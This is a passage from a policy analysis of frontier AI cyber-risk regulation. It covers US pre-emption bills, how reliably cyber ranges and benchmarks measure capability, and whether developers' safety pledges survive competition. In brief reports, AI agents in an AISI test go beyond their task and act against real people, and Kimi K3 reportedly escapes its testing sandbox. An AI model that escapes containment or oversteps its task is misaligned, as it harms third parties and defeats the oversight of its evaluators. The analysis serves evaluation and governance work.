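| Incidents that caused no actual harm | Covered | Mostly not covered |
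| A model that deceives its developer | Not covered | Covered |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audits | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors | Required in Illinois |

The draft is better than the state laws for dangerous cyber incidents that cause no injuries, and its audit requirements are stricter than anything in SB 53. But it is worse on deceptive models and slower than New York or Illinois.

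The stronger objection is that states couldn't respond if the federal rules proved inadequate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith. He and 202 other state lawmakers warned in June that the technology industry would use the clause in court against state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preventing states from acting "a generational mistake" because Congress has been slow to regulate technology.

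Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid what the Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin calls "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The trade group CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions. These figures cover state AI laws of every kind. For frontier developers, the patchwork so far consists of three similar state laws, so replacing them would save much less.

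The two sides disagree less than they appear to in these arguments. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would include a large cyberattack.

#### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The part of the draft on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's pre-emption clause is narrower and bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Trahan's office names all three as targets. But all three are older than the bill, so a court might have to decide whether their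 obligations are "new".

The bill would also let the commerce secretary do something the state laws do not allow, which is to suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

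The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still avoid it by citing another ground, such as export control, as they did with Fable 5.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives employees no way to report violations. Without employee reports, regulators would depend heavily on what companies and their auditors chose to tell them.

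#### OpenAI's route through the states

OpenAI wants a single national system but now supports state laws as a way to get there. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would pre-empt state laws, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes. The institute objects that the blueprint lists obligations that need to be introduced in order, with prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. For instance, the government can't sensibly require audits before there are qualified auditors.

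On 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. The rules would require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting, and would apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Governments would also agree on when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar safeguards that Congress could then turn into national law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

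He also announced support for four Californian bills, including SB 813 and a bill on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of them, but changed its mind because of the recent jump in models' abilities. OpenAI also wants developers to agree on standards for monitoring their models, to complement the law.

OpenAI would benefit from one predictable set of rules, but its proposal would also put pressure on Congress. If several large states adopt the same demanding safeguards, a weaker federal law becomes harder to defend. The approach works only if the states adopt matching rules, and New York and California already differ on something as simple as a reporting deadline.

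#### A federal minimum

On 19 November, after Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that this version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

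A federal minimum removes the fear that Congress will override stronger state laws, but it leaves the rules less uniform than a single national standard would. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days and New York kept its 72-hour deadline, large developers would still have to meet New York's.

Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. Suppose the federal law requires reports of all serious break-ins within 15 days, and a state requires reports within 72 hours but only when someone is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter, but its rule covers fewer break-ins. Congress could avoid much litigation by comparing the laws one provision at a time, so that developers follow the broader definition and the shorter deadline.

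## Whether cyber capability can be measured well enough to set common thresholds

A common threshold for cyber capability treats developers alike only if different testers get the same result for the same model, and it is worth enforcing only if that result tracks real harm. Much of the case for leaving developers their own policies rests on the claim that no cyber test yet meets both conditions. An industry standard, government scheme or law does not need such a test if it covers only definitions and reporting, but it does once it sets a common threshold.

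### Ten attempts are too few

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* of April 2026. In May a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

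Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled in a month, though it seems to have. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The table also includes Kimi K3's result from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and a result on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

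| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Suppose a common threshold applied to any model that finishes The Last Ones at least half the time. Either version of Mythos Preview could be above or below it. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

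More attempts would mostly solve this problem, and they are affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. Thirty successes in 100 would narrow the interval to about 22–40%. Testers can also count the steps a model completes, because a model that gets stuck at step 30 is more dangerous than one that gets stuck at step 3, even though both fail. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

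A dozen attempts are enough to compare models that are far apart. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, so the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is clear without statistical analysis. Disputes will arise over models close to a threshold, where one lucky run can decide whether a model meets it. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, according to Digital Today, and in May reported 3 of 10. That change is well within chance, but it would have moved GPT-5.5 from below a threshold of three successes in ten to meeting it.

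A standard would also have to specify which checkpoint a result covers. Otherwise a developer could test one version and release a stronger one a month later. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI warns that its estimates of what the best models can do can change with later versions of a model.

### The score depends on the budget

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers limit how many a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow tests, which cover single skills such as attacking a website, and up to 100 million on its ranges. The lower limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what new models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

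*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Performance rose log-linearly with computing effort, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and it did not plateau. For example, a model that completes 8 steps with 1 million tokens and 14 with 10 million would complete about 20 with 100 million. Two testers could therefore correctly report 14 and 20 steps for the same model because they allowed it different numbers of tokens.

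A common rule could set the token budget for tests at what a plausible attacker can afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A gang with $10,000 could pay for about 60 such runs, or for one run more than 40 times AISI's usual limit of 100 million tokens. That limit is therefore below what even a fairly poor attacker could afford, assuming the attacker can get past the model's safeguards.

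Mistakes in a test's set-up can also affect scores. An error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break in from outside. A laboratory that built the same network without the error might get a lower score. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

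Even a correct result can mislead if people quote different parts of it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median was 15.4 hours. Anyone setting a threshold based on speed would have to specify which figure counts.

None of this rules out a common threshold, because runs with a common set-up would show how much of a disagreement came from elicitation.

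### Doubling every few months

AISI summarises models' progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take. For instance, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI thought this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers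 find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using METR's data.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
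| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| METR's data, software | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 53 times |

At AISI's February rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half after one year and nine hours after two. A standard revised once a year would therefore come to cover models with about six times the horizon of those tested when it was written. Nobody has shown that harm rises in proportion to task length, so this doesn't mean the models would be six times as dangerous.

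The estimates are also shaky for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on any one model.

Fast growth makes precise measurement less important for judging when a threshold is crossed. If one laboratory's estimates of the horizon are twice as high as another's, the two would declare the same threshold crossed less than five months apart. A threshold of 40 hours would be crossed about eleven months after one of 8 hours, since a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings. Developers who can't agree on the exact number could settle for the lower one and would be early by less than a year, during which customers would live with stricter safeguards.

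Tests also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. At the February rate, the horizon more than doubles in the time it takes to build such a range.

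The best way to measure cyber capability for common thresholds is on a scale that stays usable when individual tests are replaced. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from several benchmarks using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. The method estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. On their scale, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher solves about 71% (odds of 10 to 4). When every model can solve the old tasks, testers can add harder ones and keep the same scale, as long as some models have attempted both.

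#### Moving baselines

If a threshold compares a model with freely available tools, as the Jailbreak Rating Framework does for jailbreaks, the baseline rises with every strong open-weight release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's narrow tasks. At the start of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

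If the best freely available model stays four months behind the best closed one and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model will always have about 1.8 times the horizon of the free one. A threshold of "three times what is freely available" would never trigger, even though both horizons would be 34 times as long after two years. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier ones can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

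A common standard could also require developers to report a comparison with a fixed baseline, which would show how much cyber capability had changed across all the models.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through it. Zero Energy is much closer to a real company. It has three separate administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that it has no planted route. The models had to recover the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator without being told how. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

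Several conditions still differed from a real attack, and not all in the same direction.

| Condition on Zero Energy | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, responds to alerts | Easier |
| AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords | Easier |
| The router error gave the models a head start | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
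| There were no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems | Harder |
| No human attacker steered the model | Harder |

AISI describes the results as a floor for the models' abilities. That is reasonable with respect to budgets and tools, but the models could do worse against a company whose staff watch for intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

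Adding defenders to a cyber range could greatly lower a model's score. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of provoking a response that ends the attack, a model that otherwise never failed would finish 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 10% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time. A range with defenders would therefore separate stealthy models from noisy ones, which an undefended range can't do. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It has already run models against a staging copy of its own systems, with detection that mirrors production, and every model found weaknesses worth patching.

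Realistic cyber tests can also be dangerous. AISI once gave agents internet access in a test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents went outside their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Results from before and after such a change aren't strictly comparable, so a standard should fix the level of internet access as well as the token budget.

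#### Old answers and easy tests

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All 41 date from after 2023, which reduces contamination from training data, but the data used to train a model in 2026 may still describe many of them. A model can also find answers during a test if it escapes its sandbox, as Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports Kimi K3 did.

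Testers can avoid contamination by using flaws nobody has found yet. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, does this in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the hardest, so the benchmark still has plenty of room to measure stronger models. However, a challenge gets easier for the next model once the manufacturer has published a patch for the flaw, which is a drawback for a common standard.

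Other tests are already saturated. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even with the low token limit. How saturated a test is depends heavily on which test people choose, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* show:

- 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%
- 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, or about 64%
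- all 22 medium and hard challenges in a suite of narrower skills

The same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet Irregular concluded that the model could find and exploit serious zero-days in real systems. A standard that treated failure on Zero Energy as proof of safety would have classified the model as safe.

#### Few tests of what people gain

AISI did not measure how much the models it tested on Zero Energy could help a human attacker. Trials with people are slow and expensive. If 5% of novices could complete an attack with a search engine and 15% could with the model, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A better model would probably be released before they had recruited all 280 novices and published the results.

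Social engineering, where attackers deceive people instead of breaking software, is easier to test because the outcome is whether somebody clicks. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which automated AI phishing had a click-through rate of 54%, about the same as phishing by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. The effect on real people was large, but the experiment covered only one early stage of an attack and used models from 2024.

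Real attacks provide another kind of evidence. In early 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demanded up to $500,000. He attacked real networks, which no cyber range can fully copy. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 17 he could have attacked without the model.

Trials can be useful even if they aren't run on every release. If researchers ran one large trial and gave the same models the cheaper automated tests, they could learn which scores correlate with how much a model actually helps novices. Later models would need only the automated tests, with a new trial every year or two to check that the correlation still held.

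### From a score to a risk

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of over $100 million to secure critical software. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether Anthropic overreacted, because harm also depends on who gets the model, whom they attack and how well the targets are defended.

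Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise existing thresholds for their vague wording and for treating risk as yes-or-no. A few policies have used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days for an expert attacker. OpenAI's 2023 draft would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that figure.

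The Berkeley researchers propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of causes. New evidence, such as a test result, changes the probabilities throughout the network.

A small invented network for the attack on mail servers has four variables: whether a model can write a working exploit, whether it passes a test, whether most small firms patch quickly, and whether a large wave of break-ins follows within a year.

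1. Before the test, experts put the chance that the model can write the exploit at 30%.
2. A model with the ability passes the test 80% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. The model passes. The chance that it has the ability rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%.
3. Experts think there is a 40% chance that most firms will patch quickly. They then estimate the chance of a wave of break-ins in each case:

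| | Firms patch quickly | Firms patch slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 10% | 50% |
| The model lacks the ability | 2% | 10% |

4. If the model has the ability, the chance of a wave is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%. If it lacks the ability, the same sum gives about 7%.
5. The overall chance is 0.77 × 34% + 0.23 × 7%, or about 28%. Before the test it was 15%.

If a standard set the limit at 20%, this model would need stronger safeguards. But if a government campaign raised the chance of quick patching from 40% to 90%, the risk would fall to about 11%. A capability threshold could not reflect that drop, because the model's score would stay the same.

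The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the result can depend on an expert's estimate that no test supplies. If one expert put the worst case in the table at 30% instead of 50%, the overall risk would come to about 19%, just under the limit. Jackson and colleagues concede that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate some threats in their reports to increase sales. They also say that society, not statisticians, should decide how much risk is intolerable.

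A network is still useful to people who distrust its final number. They can change one estimate at a time and see which ones affect the result, so two developers would learn whether they disagree about the model or about how quickly firms install patches. A standards body could publish common estimates for the parts that don't depend on the model, such as patching speed and the number of active criminal groups, and each developer would add its own test results. All developers' risk estimates would then share the same assumptions about the outside world, though any error in those assumptions would affect every estimate.

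### One model, two governments

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They published their findings a week after the model's release on 16 July and before the planned release of its weights, so government testers can work quickly enough to inform a decision.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Both tests put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leaders. Testers seem able to agree on a ranking before they can fix the exact level that a capability threshold needs.

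Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests. The model's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, which made its margin of error wider than other models'. The institutes also published one joint set of results, so the exercise didn't test whether two teams working separately would have agreed.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the July guidance from the institutes' international network covers the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them, so that results can be compared. It also explains how to improve elicitation step by step and what to log. If laboratories followed it, they could trace many of their disagreements to a setting or a scoring rule.

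Among the network's members, Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible but would hold back sensitive cyber datasets, because publishing them invites misuse and contamination. However, a laboratory can't repeat a test it hasn't seen, so institutes would have to share those datasets with one another in confidence. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform. For a common threshold, that means running most of the attempts on models near it.

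### A blind trial

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about repeatability. Five laboratories, for example UK AISI, CAISI, Irregular, a university group and a developer's own team, would each test the same four models under code names. Two of the four would secretly be copies of one model, to show how much each laboratory's results vary when it tests the same model twice. Every laboratory would make at least 40 attempts per model with a common set-up and 40 with its own, and would record whether each model crossed a draft threshold before seeing the other laboratories' results. The blinding would be imperfect, since experienced testers may recognise a model by its style.

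Different outcomes would support different kinds of standard. If the laboratories agreed when using the common set-up but not when using their own, a standard could use the common set-up for comparisons and leave the verdict to whoever elicits the most capability from a model. If they agreed on the scores but not on whether the model had crossed the threshold, the problem would be the threshold's wording, and better definitions would fix it. If a laboratory gave the two copies different verdicts, it would be too early to put that threshold into law.

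Scores could be repeatable and still not predict harm well. To test this, one group of forecasters could use the scores to predict, for example, how many small firms will suffer break-ins through recently patched flaws in the following year, while a second group makes the same forecasts without seeing the scores. Both groups' forecasts would then be compared with incident reports. If the first group did no better, the laboratories would be agreeing on a number that is a poor measure of danger.

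## Whether separate or shared rules hold under competition, and whom they reach

A common cyber threshold would need more than reliable measurement to work. Developers would have to follow it even when a rival doesn't, and it would have to cover the companies and stages of development in which dangerous models appear.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective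 regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The episode is therefore good evidence of how a leading developer expects competition to play out, but much weaker evidence of competition's actual effects. GovAI also points out that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. The gap between the two roughly measures how much additional protection Anthropic thinks it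 can't commit to alone.

An appendix to version 3.4 ties three commitments to competitors' behaviour.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
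| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of the three commitments covers the case that first worried Anthropic, in which careless competitors are as advanced as Anthropic. For such cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The first two commitments also apply only to models that can roughly replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model that was dangerous only because it could break into computers would trigger neither.

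Even the first commitment may not last long enough for Anthropic to fix a serious problem. Suppose the company leads by three months and regards a lead of one month or less as insignificant. It could stop delaying after two months, even if the safeguards needed four.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently, but he reads the new policy as basically giving up on hard limits. That is a loss, because competitors and regulators can predict what a company will do from a promise with a fixed trigger, but not from a promise to consider pausing.

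### A similar clause at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a clause about its competitors in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It would first have to

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
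- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but a rewrite of the framework was under way by August and could change the clause.

The third condition is easy to meet in the situation the clause is for, although it looks like the strictest. If a criminal can already get a dangerous model from a careless rival, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the total risk. The fourth condition presumably requires OpenAI to be more protective than the rival. If it costs an attacker $100,000 to get past OpenAI's safeguards and $1,000 to get past the rival's, OpenAI could let the cost of getting past its own fall to $2,000 and still meet the condition.

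Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can reach the same result without such a clause, since they have compared their models with the tools already available.

The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is the most useful part of OpenAI's clause, because it lets outsiders see whether competition has weakened the company's rules. A common standard could require every developer to acknowledge its adjustments and include its evidence about the rival.

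### Delays that companies chose

Several developers held back models in 2026 though no law required it. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary, *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Developer | What it held back | Period |
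|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | From November 2026 to January 2027 or later |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

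OpenAI acted after its own researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei said Anthropic's training delay was proactive and not a response to a security incident. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It would use up half of a three-month lead. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February, competitors' cyber time horizons would grow by about 23% in six weeks. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over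 safety concerns*. A six-week delay may therefore set Anthropic back as much as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new one, while Anthropic kept releasing commercial products. It still believes Anthropic moved the date, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check such dates and publish a short confirmation.

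The delays show that a developer can hold a model back without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But each company chose the length of its own delay, and most of these decisions came when public concern about AI incidents was high. Amodei says Anthropic will wait beyond January if its safety work isn't ready. If OpenAI released a much stronger model in February and Anthropic was still waiting in March, that would be far better evidence that voluntary restraint holds under competition.

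### Whether a shared rule sinks to its least willing member

A rule that every developer must accept could end up only as strict as the least careful developer will tolerate. Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, through a "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

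Amodei's account is plausible, but he has an interest in it because it justifies Anthropic's place at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to lead also pushes its competitors to build faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. The footnote weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge, since a company that paused and fell behind would keep some of its influence.

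The record of shared commitments is mixed. Sixteen companies could sign the Seoul commitments partly because each remained free to set its own thresholds, which fits the pessimistic view. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps, which fits the optimistic view. But giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop costs little compared with delaying a product. Shared rules might follow the most willing developer where safety measures cost little and the least willing where they cost a lot, though two examples can't establish that.

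Anthropic's waiting period suggests that a shared rule could be much stricter than one a company adopts alone. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. He would apparently accept a delay four to six times as long if his competitors had to accept it too. He risks little by asking for a law that may never pass, so it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic signed a contract to wait 60 days as soon as two named rivals did the same.

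Grades like those SaferAI gave to twelve companies' policies could show the effect of a shared standard if graders scored every policy before the standard took effect and again a year later. If the lowest scores rose and the highest did not change, the standard would be improving weak developers' policies. If the highest scores fell, careful companies would be using the standard as an excuse to do less.

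### One careless developer among five

The least careful developer can account for most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a severe cyber incident in a given year, and a fifth has a 10% chance. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%.

| Change | Chance of at least one severe incident |
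|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 11.8% |
| The careful four stop altogether | 10.0% |
| The fifth comes down to 5%, and the others stay at 1% | 8.7% |
| The fifth comes down to 1% | 4.9% |
| All five settle at 5% | 22.6% |

Bringing the fifth developer up to the others' standard reduces risk far more than closing the other four companies. The last row shows the danger of a weak compromise. Everyone is safer if the careful four treat the agreed level as a minimum and stay at 1%, but the total risk rises by two-thirds if they relax to 5% because the standard allows it. If all five developers had the same level of risk, it would have to be below about 2.9% to improve on having no standard.

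Independence is a doubtful assumption, because one new jailbreak might work on several models at once, but the assumption hardly matters in this example. However closely the incidents are linked, the starting total is between 10%, the largest single risk, and 14%, the sum of all five. If the fifth developer reduces its risk to 1%, the total is between 1% and 5%.

The example also quantifies Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If one careful developer stopped and the others didn't change, the total risk would fall from 13.5% to 12.7%. But if its customers and staff moved to the fifth developer and raised that company's risk from 10% to more than 10.9%, the pause would make the world less safe. Even a small increase in the careless company's risk could therefore outweigh the benefit of pausing. Nobody has measured that effect. Data on where customers go when a developer holds back a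 model would help, and Fable 5's 19-day absence in June could supply some.

In reality, nobody knows which company is the fifth. It may be one that doesn't belong to an industry body, or one with a good policy but a badly secured test environment.

### Break-ins before release

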